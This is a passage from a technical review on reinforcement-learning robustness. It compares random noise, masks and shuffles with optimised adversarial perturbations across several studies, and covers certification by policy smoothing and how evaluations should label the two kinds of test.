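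Two features of the design exaggerate the gap, though probably not by much. First, although both tests have the same limit, uniform noise moves a reading by half the limit on average, whereas an attack can hold every reading at the limit. A random test that moved every reading up or down by the full amount would be a closer match. Second, Zhang and colleagues report the lowest return that the learned adversary achieved over many settings, so the result partly reflects bad luck for the policy. But this kind of selection typically lowers the reported return by a couple of hundred points at this number of episodes, and the two Ant results are 6,133 points apart.

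### The ranking reversal

A tester who used only random noise would rank the standard policies above the SA-PPO ones on two of the four robots, Ant (5,261 to 4,986) and HalfCheetah (5,486 to 3,619). Under the learned adversary, SA-PPO led on both, by 2,511 to −872 on Ant and 3,028 to −660 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper and Walker2d, SA-PPO led under both tests.

On HalfCheetah, the standard policy's lead under noise is more than nine standard errors, which is too large for sampling error to explain the reversal. On Ant, its lead under noise is 275 points, or about 1.8 standard errors, so the two policies might be equally good under noise. The standard Ant policy clearly collapses under attack.

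The reversal is in absolute return, and it disappears when each policy's return is divided by its own clean return. By that measure, SA-PPO did better on all four robots under both tests. Absolute return under random noise mostly reflects clean return. On HalfCheetah, the standard policy earned almost twice as much as the SA-PPO policy on clean readings, and random noise reduced that lead too little to change the order.

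The right measure depends on the decision. An operator who expects nothing worse than sensor noise should prefer the standard HalfCheetah policy, because 5,486 points are better than 3,619, whatever each policy earned without noise. Someone who wants to know which policy is less sensitive to false readings should compare the share of its return that each one kept. On these robots, the policy that kept the larger share under noise also held up better under attack, but the shares did not show how badly the other would do. The standard Ant policy kept 93 per cent of its return under noise, yet an attacker could drive the robot backwards.

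The shares are flawed too, because they don't measure damage alone. Noise raised the SA-PPO return by 380 points on Walker2d and by 694 on Ant, in both cases far more than sampling error would explain, and one share came to 116 per cent. Zhang and colleagues offer no reason for the increases.

### Atari games

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) reports a similar comparison on three Atari games. Random noise and attacks could both change each pixel by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. Wang drew the noise uniformly within that limit and computed the attacks with seven steps of PGD. The table shows the standard policies and the policies trained with Wang's defence, ATPA, which attacks the policy throughout training. The last column gives the lowest return under three versions of the attack.

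| Game and training | Clean | Random noise | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, standard | 99.4 | 98.7 | −8.9 |
| Boxing, ATPA | 98.2 | 98.3 | 97.6 |
| SpaceInvaders, standard | 2,836 | 2,846 | 63 |
| SpaceInvaders, ATPA | 2,719 | 2,728 | 2,558 |
| Carnival, standard | 4,387 | 4,389 | 524 |
| Carnival, ATPA | 4,586 | 4,585 | 4,506 |

Both kinds of policy resisted the random noise almost completely. The attack left the standard SpaceInvaders policy with 2 per cent of its clean return and the ATPA policy with 94 per cent.

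The ranking reverses again in SpaceInvaders and, by a margin of 0.4 points, in Boxing. In Carnival the ATPA policy led in both tests. Dividing by the clean return helped on the robots, but here the random test still does not show which policies an attacker can defeat. Both SpaceInvaders policies kept 100.3 per cent of their clean return under noise. Wang also tested two older defences, and all twelve combinations of game and training method kept between 98.7 and 101.5 per cent.

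The likely reason is that noise of this size is too weak to disturb any of the policies. In the robot study, the noise was strong enough to reduce the return of three of the four standard policies by more than a fifth, and it revealed a difference between the two training methods. Stronger noise might have revealed a difference between Wang's policies too, but a tester couldn't tell from the noise results alone how strong to make it.

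The ATPA figures are only upper limits on worst-case performance. All three attacks work on one frame at a time, the ATPA policies had trained against one of them, and Wang did not test a learned adversary that plans ahead.

### Interference with a driver's actions

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) compared random and adversarial interference with a driving policy's actions, rather than its observations, on a simulated racing track. After every ten actions by the policy, the car took one action chosen at random in the random test, or by a trained adversary in the adversarial test. Both tests therefore allowed the same amount of interference.

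Pan and colleagues tested six driving policies. One used a single network to estimate the value of each action, and the other five used an ensemble of ten estimates. The risk-averse versions preferred actions on which the ten estimates agreed. The score in the table counts only a penalty of 2.5 for getting stuck or damaging the car, so the best possible score is zero.

| Driver | No interference | Random | Adversarial |
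|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, trained with random interference | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, trained with an adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Risk-averse ensemble, trained with random interference | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Risk-averse ensemble, trained with an adversary | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The adversary did at least as much harm as random interference to every driver, but the difference varied widely. For the single-network driver, random interference added about two-thirds as much penalty as the adversary did, so a random test would have exposed its weakness. For the plain ensemble, random interference added only 0.2 to the penalty, while the adversary added 1.6. Pan and colleagues explain that forcing a crash takes many deliberate actions in one direction, which random interference rarely produces.

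Two drivers rank differently under the two tests. The risk-averse ensemble trained with random interference scored slightly better than the plain ensemble trained with an adversary when the interference was random (−0.4 against −0.5), and much worse when it was adversarial (−2.0 against −1.0). The reversal is weak evidence, because a difference of 0.1 amounts to one extra penalty in 25 episodes and the table has no error bars. It also disappears, as on the robots, when the drivers are compared by how much the interference lowered their scores. Random interference lowered the first driver's score by 0.31 and the second's by 0.20.

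The same driver came first in all three columns, so the two tests can agree on the best policy. Pan and colleagues describe the opponent only as a trained adversary. If all six drivers faced the same adversary, it was not optimised against each of them, and the results may overstate the robustness of the drivers it did not train with.

### Removing actions from card players

Kujur's May 2026 study compared random and learned removal of legal moves in Leduc poker. It also tested neural-network players on larger decks. With 40 cards, the player lost 3.00 units per hand when a learned adversary removed moves, 0.63 when moves were removed at random, and 0.09 when every move was available.

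Kujur describes this as 4.8 times the damage, and reports that the ratio grew with the size of the game, from 2.2 to 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. Those ratios compare total losses, which include what the player would have lost anyway (0.09 in the largest game). Subtracting that baseline from both totals measures the damage better, and gives ratios of 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4, from the smallest game to the largest. On this measure, the adversary's advantage over random removal is still clearly larger in the bigger games than in the smallest, but it stops growing after the second game.

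The players kept training while the moves were missing. In one check, Kujur applied a mask to a trained Leduc player only during evaluation, and its average fell from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.58. When training continued under the mask, the loss reached 2.65, so less than a quarter of the eventual drop was present at the start. The check did not include a random mask, so it can't show how much more an adversarial mask would hurt a frozen policy than a random one would.

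### A 2026 benchmark with unequal budgets

In *RobustRLlib*, the most recent of the six studies, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) included both kinds of disturbance in a general benchmark. They collected 17 robust training methods in one software library and ran frozen policies under a large set of disturbances. They trained each method five times and, in the standard tasks, evaluated each policy for 20 episodes per condition. For false observations on Hopper, they used three kinds of random noise and two strengths of the maximal action difference attack (MAD).

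Two forms of the noise had a standard deviation or range of 0.10, and the third had one equal to a tenth of each reading's normal spread. The attack could change a reading by 0.02 or 0.05. In the Pong study, a smaller perturbation did more harm than a larger one, so the difference in size did not undermine the conclusion. Here, a policy that scored better under the attack than under the noise might be robust, or it might have faced a change a fifth as large.

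The main ranking also combines the five conditions into one result for observation shifts, so it does not show whether a highly ranked method coped with the noise, the attack or both. ATLA-SA-PPO, the online method that came first, had trained against a learned adversary for about five million steps, while ordinary PPO had trained for two million. ATLA-SA-PPO also uses a network with memory, but Chen and colleagues say their attack needs a network without memory, so the attack may not have been equally effective against the two methods.

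MAD is a fairly weak attack. In the 2021 study, it reduced the standard Hopper policy's return to 1,410, while the learned adversary reduced it to 636 with the same budget. A quick attack is a reasonable choice for Chen and colleagues, who wanted to compare training methods across many kinds of shift, including delays, changed physics and altered scenes. Measuring the gap between robustness to random corruption and robustness to adversarial perturbation would require a stronger attack, and random noise held to the same limit as the attack.

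### Attacks that did less harm than noise

In practice, attacks sometimes leave a policy with a higher return than random noise of the same budget does. When this happens, the attack has missed a more damaging perturbation, because the worst-case return can't be higher than the average return under random noise.

Zhang and colleagues included an older attack that follows the gradient of a value estimate. The SA-PPO Hopper policy scored higher under this attack than under random noise, averaging 3,789 points against 2,710, a difference of more than nine standard errors. A tester who ran only the older attack would also have missed the ranking reversal, because the standard policies stayed ahead under it, as they had under random noise. They led by 4,934 to 4,805 on Ant and by 5,761 to 3,589 on HalfCheetah.

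Kujur found a case in Kuhn poker, a small game in which the player has only six decision points. The table shows the player's average result per hand when the program could remove moves at some of these points.

| Decision points affected | Learned removal | Random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.41 |
| 5 | −0.72 | −0.66 |
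| 6 | −0.98 | −0.92 |

With no moves removed, the average was −0.02. When moves were removed at one decision point, the learned adversary did about three-quarters of the damage it did at four, and random removal did almost none. At four, random removal did more harm than the adversary, and the 95 per cent intervals (±0.04) don't overlap. The adversary could presumably have used masks at least as harmful as the average random one, but it did not find them in training. At six, both programs affect every decision point, so there is little left to choose.

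The ratio between the two tests therefore depends on the budget as well as the policy. Comparing them only at a budget of one decision point would suggest an enormous gap, while comparing them only at four would suggest that the adversary has no advantage over random corruption. Neither comparison alone would summarize well how this player responds to missing moves.

### Many episodes, few policies

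The results of these studies are less certain than the number of episodes can make them look. Wang averaged each figure over 2,500 episodes, 500 from each of five trained policies. This gives a precise estimate for those five policies. How another policy from the same training method would do depends on the variation between training runs, and Wang has only five runs from which to estimate it.

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies with each method, attacked them all, and reported the one with median robustness under attack. This guards against reporting an unusually weak or strong policy, but the chosen policy may not be typical under random noise, so the size of the ranking reversal could differ for another of the 21.

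The standard HalfCheetah policy earned 5,486 points under noise but ran backwards under attack. This one example shows that a good result on the random test does not guarantee a good result on the adversarial test. Estimating how often training produces such policies would take many more training runs.

### The missing comparison for masks and shuffles

None of the six studies compares a random mask of a policy's observations with an optimised mask of the same size, or a random shuffle with an optimised one. Four make small changes to observed values, and the other two interfere with actions. Among the mask studies described earlier, Eysenbach and colleagues tested dropped observations and optimised perturbations in separate experiments, and Yang and colleagues tested their cooking agent PIP only under random blackouts and shuffles.

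None of the closest substitutes is an exact match. Kujur compares masks of equal size, but they apply to actions, not observations. Kos and Song's timing experiment compares equal numbers of disturbed frames, but those frames contained false information rather than no information. Radio jamming calculations cover lost observations, but in linear systems with known equations.

The gap for masks may be smaller than the gap for small perturbations, because a blank observation can't steer the policy towards a particular bad action as precisely as a false reading can, and a policy with memory may cope with even well-placed masking. But the gap could also be large if the policy relies on a few moments or a few sensors. For shuffles, the gap can be zero, as it is for the policy that averages its readings.

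PIP would suit the experiment. The tester would freeze the policy and fix the number of blackouts per episode. In one set of episodes, the blackouts would occur at random times, and in the other, an adversary trained against PIP would choose the times. If both sets used the same partners and starting roles, the difference in average return would measure the effect of the adversary's timing.

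## When random tests do bear on adversarial robustness

Random tests can provide evidence about adversarial robustness, although a good result does not establish it. A bad result is evidence that a policy lacks robustness, even if the tester knows nothing else about the policy. A good result is evidence of robustness only if the tester also knows something about the policy, such as the shape of its decision boundaries or a symmetry in its design, or if the random noise stays on when the policy is in use.

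### A bad random result carries over

If every random corruption in a test lies inside the attacker's perturbation set, the worst-case return can't be higher than the average return in that test. For example, the cooking agent PIP averaged 187.8 when random shuffling was applied to each channel at a rate of 0.2. Apart from sampling error, an attacker who can shuffle any channel at any step can therefore reduce PIP's average return to 187.8 or less, and nobody has to build the attack to show this. This holds even if the shuffling destroys information that every policy needs.

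A policy's average return under random corruption is guaranteed to be an upper limit on its return against an attacker only if the attacker could produce the same corruptions. Random blackouts at a rate of 0.2 cover 480 steps of a 2,400-step episode on average, but about half of all episodes contain more than 480. An attacker limited to 480 blackouts could not reproduce those episodes, so PIP's average of 207.1 under blackout is not strictly an upper limit on its return against that attacker. The average is practically an upper limit for an attacker allowed 550 blackouts, because fewer than one random episode in a thousand would contain more.

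The mismatch can be much larger. The 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues limited the attack on Hopper's readings to much smaller changes than some of the random noise made. A policy that collapsed under that noise might still withstand every attack within the smaller limit.

### Errors under noise and the nearest failure

Random errors can also indicate how close the nearest failure is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues studied this relation in image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). They added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input value.

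Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry an input across it, and that part has standard deviation $\sigma$ however many input values there are. If a share $\mu$ of noisy inputs end up on the wrong side, the distance from the clean input to the boundary is

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An error rate of 1 per cent puts the boundary $2.33\sigma$ away. The noise vectors themselves are much longer, typically $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ input values, or $100\sigma$ when $d = 10{,}000$. A tester who sees one error in a hundred at a distance of $100\sigma$ can infer that a well-aimed change about 43 times shorter would also cause an error.

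The invented policy that averages 10,000 readings has this kind of boundary. Its readings average 0.1, so the shortest change that reverses its action lowers every reading by 0.1 and has length 10. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 4.3$ would reverse the action 1 per cent of the time, and applying the formula to that error rate gives the distance of 10. With $\sigma = 1$, the boundary is $10\sigma$ away, and the tester would practically never see an error.

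Real networks don't have perfectly flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements. For each test image they found the noise level that produced 1 per cent errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. A classifier trained against attacks departed from it most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. (PGD can miss nearer errors, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.)

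One of their examples shows how the estimate can go wrong. Noise of size 0.08 caused a picture of a panda to be labelled "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time, which gives an estimated distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary. A search for that label found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. But a search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, a much closer error that the poodle error rate did not predict.

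The formula is much less useful when the tester sees no errors. By the rule of three, 1,000 error-free trials show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.003) \approx -2.75$, this supports a distance to the boundary of at least about $2.75\sigma$, but only if the boundary is flat. A million error-free trials would raise this lower bound to about $4.5\sigma$. Raising it to $10\sigma$, a tenth of the length of the noise in 10,000 dimensions, would require about $4 \times 10^{23}$ error-free trials.

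If the boundary is not flat, the error rate does not determine the distance to the nearest error. A thin spike of errors could reach almost to the clean input, yet random noise would hardly ever land in it. Conversely, if errors began only at a distance of $100\sigma$ from the clean input, in every direction, about half of the noisy inputs would still produce errors.

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to derive a weaker statement that needs no assumption about the boundary. If a share $\mu$ of noisy inputs are errors, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy inputs lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy inputs, not the clean one. The theorem limits how far away errors can be but does not guarantee a safe distance.

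It is doubtful whether trained policies have flat boundaries between actions. Kos and Song mapped the actions of their Pong policy around one video frame, along the direction of an FGSM perturbation and a random direction at right angles to it. The map was fragmented, with small changes in the image switching the policy from one action to another. It stayed fragmented after they merged actions that have the same effect in the game. Some of the fragmentation may come from the policy's randomness, because each point shows the most common of only seven sampled actions.

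Even if the decision boundary is flat, the formula gives only the distance to a different action at one step, not the loss of return over an episode. It also applies only to Gaussian noise, so it can't convert a failure rate under random masks or shuffles into a distance.

Noise tests can help expose false defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for image classifiers, including image compression and random resizing, all of which other researchers had already broken. These defences had only masked gradients, without moving errors farther from the original images, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a defence appears to resist attacks but does not improve accuracy under noise, a tester should suspect that the attacks are failing because of gradient masking.

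That suspicion can be wrong, however. A handwritten-digit classifier trained against small attacks resisted them better than an ordinary classifier, but scored only 78.2 per cent under Gaussian noise, while the ordinary one scored 96.9 per cent. The trained classifier had apparently learned to apply a brightness threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes but not large ones.

### Policies that ignore input order

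For some shuffles, a mathematical proof can replace the random test altogether. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built agents whose actions do not depend on the order of their inputs. Each input goes to its own copy of the same small network. Copy $j$ turns its input into a key $k_j$, which helps to identify what kind of reading it is, and a value $v_j$, which carries its content. The agent then combines the messages using fixed vectors $q_i$:

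$$m_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} g(q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j,$$

where $g$ sets the weight of each message. Rearranging the inputs only rearranges the terms of the sum, so $m_i$ stays the same, and so does every action the agent computes from it. The agent is therefore safe against every fixed rearrangement, including the worst one. A thousand random arrangements would add nothing to the proof, although a few are worth running to check that the software matches the mathematics.

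The measurements support this. In a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it, an ordinary network averaged 593 points with its five inputs in the usual order and 38 with them shuffled. The order-independent agent averaged 472 with the usual order and 471 with the inputs shuffled. It scored lower than the ordinary network in the usual order because it needs some time in each episode to work out which input is which.

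To do that, the agent needs memory. The joint angles and speeds of a robot's legs, for example, cover the same numerical range and change in similar ways. Tang and Ha therefore let each copy of the small network use the agent's previous action and recent readings from its own input. A copy can then learn how its input responds when the agent moves a particular joint.

The proof assumes that each input stays in its place throughout the episode. If the cart's sensors change places halfway through, the copy that has been following the speed suddenly receives the angle, while its memory still describes the speed. The sum is still independent of order, but the keys going into it are now wrong. The proof doesn't cover this case, so Tang and Ha had to test it. They reshuffled the inputs at regular intervals and obtained these average scores:

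| Steps between reshuffles | Cart and pole | Ant robot | Pong | Car racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |
| 100 | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| 500 | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| No reshuffling | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |

The Ant robot kept 80 per cent of its score when its inputs were reshuffled every 25 steps, while the Pong agent went from winning every point to losing nearly every one. The random test is enough to show that the Pong agent is not robust to an attacker who can reorder its inputs every 25 steps, because such an attacker can do at least as much damage. The test does not show whether the Ant and car racing agents are robust, because an attacker could choose the new order and, if the threat model allows it, when to change it.

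The proof also covers only rearrangements of whole inputs. In the image-based tasks, each input was a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, so the proof covers swapping patches but not moving pixels within a patch. The test on PIP shuffled each selected channel separately, which breaks the alignment between channels, and an agent that ignores the order of whole map squares would have no guarantee against this. Ignoring order also does not protect an agent from false values, as the policy that averages its readings shows.

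### Noise as part of the deployed policy

Random noise can provide a guarantee against attack if the policy uses that noise in operation. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes policy smoothing, in which the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observation at every step and acts on the result. If an attacker's change is small compared with $\sigma$, the altered and true observations are statistically hard to distinguish once noise is added, so the attacker can't change the agent's chances of success by much.

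The attacker has a budget $B$ for the Euclidean length of all the changes in an episode taken together:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change at step $t$. Suppose that without an attack the noisy agent achieves some outcome, such as a return above a chosen threshold, with probability at least $p$. Kumar and colleagues proved that under any attack within the budget, the probability is at least

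$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the warehouse cart adds noise to its own readings and still reaches the bay in 99 per cent of runs, it reaches the bay in at least 91 per cent of runs against an attacker with $B = \sigma$. The guarantee falls to 63 per cent for $B = 2\sigma$ and 25 per cent for $B = 3\sigma$.

Earlier smoothing guarantees for image classifiers do not carry over directly, because the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has just drawn, and an attacker can use this to choose the next change during an episode. Kumar and colleagues first proved that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then proved that no adaptive attacker can push the probability lower than a simple attacker could in the least favourable environment. The simple attacker uses its whole budget to change one number in the first observation, and the effect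 is easy to calculate.

If the noisy agent succeeds in all 1,000 independent runs of a random test, its success rate is at least 99.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the guaranteed success rate stays at 50 per cent or more up to $B = 2.75\sigma$. The formula for flat boundaries gave the same figure, but this result requires no assumption about boundaries because the noise is part of the policy.

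To certify an average return, Kumar and colleagues run the noisy agent many times and record how often its return exceeds each possible threshold. They lower these frequencies slightly to allow for sampling error, apply the guarantee to each one, and add up the results to get a lower limit on the average. With 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, one standard correction lowers each frequency by 1.4 percentage points.

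They did this for four tasks. In a pole-balancing task and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the noisy agent's certified minimum return was higher than an undefended agent's return under an actual attack. Their attack on the noisy agents did much less damage than the certificates allow. They could not tell whether the certified minimums were too low or the attack was too weak.

The guarantee applies only to the agent with noise, so a policy evaluated with noise but deployed without it has no certificate. The noise must also be added after the attacker's change, and the attacker must not be able to predict it. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the attacker can alter each video frame only when it first arrives, not once it is in the agent's memory.

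A budget for the whole episode is also much tighter than the limits in most attack studies. In the 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker could change each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings by up to 0.15 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the total length of these changes can reach $0.15 \times \sqrt{17{,}000} \approx 19.6$. To guarantee that a 99 per cent success rate would not fall below 50 per cent against that attacker, the agent would have to add noise with $\sigma = 8.4$ to every reading, 56 times the attacker's limit. The robot probably could not run with that much noise. Masks also use up the budget quickly, because replacing a distance of three metres with zero is a change of length 3 if the readings are in metres.

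Long episodes cause a further problem. Kumar and colleagues obtained no useful certificate for a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has 21 points. The guarantee must hold even if one early change ruins everything that follows. In Pong, the players nearly start afresh after each point, so a real attacker would have to use some of the budget on every point. The guarantee doesn't reflect this because it uses no information about the game. Without such information it cannot be improved, as Kumar and colleagues showed by constructing a case in which an attacker holds the policy to exactly the guaranteed minimum.

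Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, developed certificates for policies that choose the action with the highest $Q$ value. Their first method averages each action's $Q$ value over many noisy copies of the observation and then takes the best action. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The choice of action stays the same for any change to the observation shorter than

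$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right).$$

With $q_1 = 0.7$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, this distance is $0.26\sigma$. More noise increases $\sigma$ but usually brings $q_1$ and $q_2$ closer together, so each combination of policy and game has a best noise level. The method also needs the full range of the network's $Q$ values, which Wu and colleagues estimate from a sample of states.

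Their second method certifies the return of an agent that adds noise once per step. If an attacker can make a change of length $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, a low percentile of the returns without an attack is a lower bound on the median return under attack. For $H = 400$ and $\epsilon = 0.05\sigma$, this percentile is the 16th.

A third method uses the distances $r$ to list every action that an attacker could cause at each step, follows all the resulting episodes, and reports the lowest return. This gives a guaranteed minimum return, but it requires a deterministic environment, and the number of episodes can grow very quickly.

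Wu and colleagues applied these methods to nine kinds of training. Some policies had the same return under an actual attack but very different certificates. In Pong, the third method gave a minimum above zero only for low noise and small attacks. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later computed a lower limit on the average return for agents that add noise once per step. It finds this limit directly by solving an optimisation problem, instead of building it up from thresholds.

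### Training on noise

Developers often use random noise during training in the hope that the finished policy will also resist attacks. In 2017, Kos and Song took a trained Pong policy, continued training it with random noise on every frame, then froze it and attacked it with FGSM. With enough noise in training, the policy withstood FGSM perturbations that had defeated the original. Retraining on FGSM perturbations seemed to work better, and it also helped against perturbations much larger than those in training.

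They called these results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed. FGSM is a weak attack, so the policy's worst case may have hardly changed despite the gain. Their maps of the policy's actions support this caution, because the regions looked even more fragmented after retraining.

The 2019 evidence for image classifiers is somewhat stronger. Ford and colleagues trained classifiers on images with Gaussian noise and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. Training with noise made them moderately more robust to the attacks, though less so than training against attacks did. This fits the pattern that classifiers with fewer errors under noise tend to have decision boundaries farther from the images.

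Other random changes in training are meant to help an agent cope with unfamiliar scenery. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) passed a game-playing agent's images through a layer with random weights, which they redrew throughout training so that colours and textures kept changing. In one experiment, the agent's success rate against unfamiliar backgrounds rose from 34.6 to 78.1 per cent. Nobody chose those backgrounds to defeat the agent, so the gain does not measure adversarial robustness.

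Stronger tests of noise-trained policies are less encouraging. Wu and colleagues tested nine policies, including one trained with Gaussian noise. In the game Freeway, the certificates for that policy and for one with ordinary adversarial training barely improved as the smoothing noise increased, while those for three policies whose training objectives penalise sensitivity to small perturbations rose steadily. In the driving study by Pan and colleagues, training with random interference improved the plain ensemble's score against an adversary only about a quarter as much as training with an adversary did.

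### Ordinary changes and adversarially trained policies

If an attacker cannot push a policy's return below some level, random corruption within the same perturbation set cannot push its average return below that level either. Most ordinary disturbances lie outside that set, so an adversarially robust policy may still cope poorly with them.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies on images altered by changes such as blur, a slight rotation, a shift of a few pixels, or different brightness and contrast. These changes followed fixed rules that used no information about the policy, but they could do as much damage as an optimised perturbation. In BankHeist, a rotation of 1.4 degrees reduced an ordinary policy's score to 2, compared with 15 under the optimised perturbation. In Pong, a shift of two pixels along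 one axis and one along the other made the policy lose every point.

Korkmaz then tested policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method, which penalises changes of action under small perturbations. These policies were more vulnerable to several of the ordinary changes than policies trained without it. A likely reason is that the method protects against tiny changes to each pixel, while shifting the image by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white.

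Korkmaz's changes were fixed, not random, and their strength differed from game to game, with rotations ranging from 1.4 to 5 degrees. If Korkmaz chose the settings because they did harm, the results overstate the damage from a typical rotation or shift. Even then, the comparison between the two kinds of training would still show that robustness to small perturbations does not guarantee robustness to other changes.

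Image classifiers show a more mixed pattern. In tests by Ford and colleagues, a classifier trained against attacks averaged 80.9 per cent accuracy over a wide range of corruptions, compared with 76.3 per cent for an ordinary one. It scored much higher on images that looked as if seen through frosted glass (80.2 against 51.1 per cent), but much lower under the most severe loss of contrast (55.3 against 85.7 per cent). An operator who expects masks or shuffles should therefore test for them even if the policy has passed a strong adversarial test with small perturbations.

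## How evaluations should label and separate the two

The name of a test often doesn't show whether a policy faced random corruption or an optimised perturbation. Researchers use "attack" and "adversary" for both, and some benchmarks average the two kinds of result into one score.

### Random noise under other names

Zhang and colleagues (2021) list "six adversarial attacks", one of which is uniform random noise. Including it was useful because the comparison with noise shows whether a search is working. Their oldest attack failed this check in four of eight comparisons, although in one of them the difference was only 8 points. Including noise did not distort their worst-case figures in these comparisons, because the learned adversary always produced the lowest return. But someone who later writes that a policy "survived six adversarial attacks" will imply six searches when there were five.

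Gu and colleagues use the terms more loosely in Robust Gymnasium. They define random and adversarial disturbances as separate modes, and in one experiment they describe Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 as random. But the caption under the results calls the same noise an "adversary attack", so someone who looks only at the graphs and their caption would conclude that the policies had faced an adversary.

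Their appendix also ranks the two modes by difficulty, from "Random attack (Easy)" to "Adversarial attack (Hard)". This gives benchmark users a sensible order to work through, but the order reverses when a poor search for adversarial perturbations finds ones that do less harm than random noise.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) uses the name "random network adversary" for a neural network with random weights that disturbs the simulated hand during training. The name makes some sense because the network's output depends on its input, so it can push in a consistent direction, as a trained adversary might, but nobody trains this network to harm the policy's performance.

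*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing policies under attack, includes Gaussian noise as a defence. It can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each observation after the attack has altered it, to try to mask the alteration. Another paper classes adding random noise to an observation as an attack.

### Labelling by selection

A more reliable rule is to label a disturbance by how it was selected, regardless of its size. If the tester drew it from a fixed distribution without using the policy's behaviour, it is random corruption. If a person or program used the policy's behaviour to find a harmful disturbance, it is an optimised perturbation.

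| Disturbance | How the tester selects it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise at the attacker's full budget | Draws it from a fixed distribution | Random corruption |
| One very long blackout at a random time | Draws the starting step | Random corruption, though severe |
| A network with random weights, redrawn each episode | Draws the weights | Random corruption |
| The most harmful of 100 such networks | Compares the policy's returns | Optimised perturbation |
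| A tiny FGSM change | Follows the policy's gradient | Optimised perturbation, though small |
| The same rotation of every movement command | Fixes the angle in advance | Fixed change |

The last row is needed because some disturbances are neither random nor optimised. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues classify a 70-degree rotation of a policy's movement commands as adversarial. The rotation would be an optimised perturbation if the tester tried many angles and kept the most harmful one. But if the tester picked the angle beforehand, the rotation is the same for every policy and resembles a badly fitted steering motor more than an attack.

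Another disturbance in the same benchmark subtracts part of the action the policy has just chosen. This is an attack because it depends on the policy's action and is designed to oppose it. But it involves no search, so a policy that withstands it may still fail against a stronger attack.

Gu and colleagues' main example of the adversarial mode uses a large language model. At each attacked step, the model receives the current state, the current and previous rewards, and a permitted range for the noise. Gu and colleagues instruct it to disturb the observation if the reward has risen, and its reply becomes the policy's new observation. In a test on the Ant robot, this attack lowered the return of a standard learning algorithm more than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did.

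"Adversarial" is the right label under the selection rule because the model uses the rewards to decide when to interfere. But the search is very limited, since the instructions don't include the policy's actions and the model gives one answer per attack without training on earlier results. The comparison with random noise also needs care because, as in the Pong study, the noise only pushes readings upward, here by 0.5 on average.

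### What a report should state

A report should include more than the label, because two random tests or two attacks can differ in every other respect. The table lists what else to include, with two tests of the warehouse cart as examples. Both tests hide one of the cart's eight readings at each step of a 500-step episode.

| Item | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The readings that reach the trained policy | The readings that reach the trained policy |
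| Distribution or perturbation set | Each reading is equally likely to become zero | Any one reading may become zero |
| Who or what selects the change | A random number generator | A learned adversary trained against this policy |
| Knowledge of the policy | None | Can run the policy, but can't read its parameters |
| Budget per step | One reading | One reading |
| Budget per episode | 500 hidden readings | 500 hidden readings |
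| Coordination over time | None, with a fresh draw at each step | Planned over the whole episode |
| Search effort | None | 200 adversaries, each trained for a million steps |
| What the figure means | Mean over 1,000 episodes | Lowest mean among the adversaries, measured again on 1,000 fresh episodes |

A certificate would need its own column, with the assumptions behind the proof in place of the search effort.

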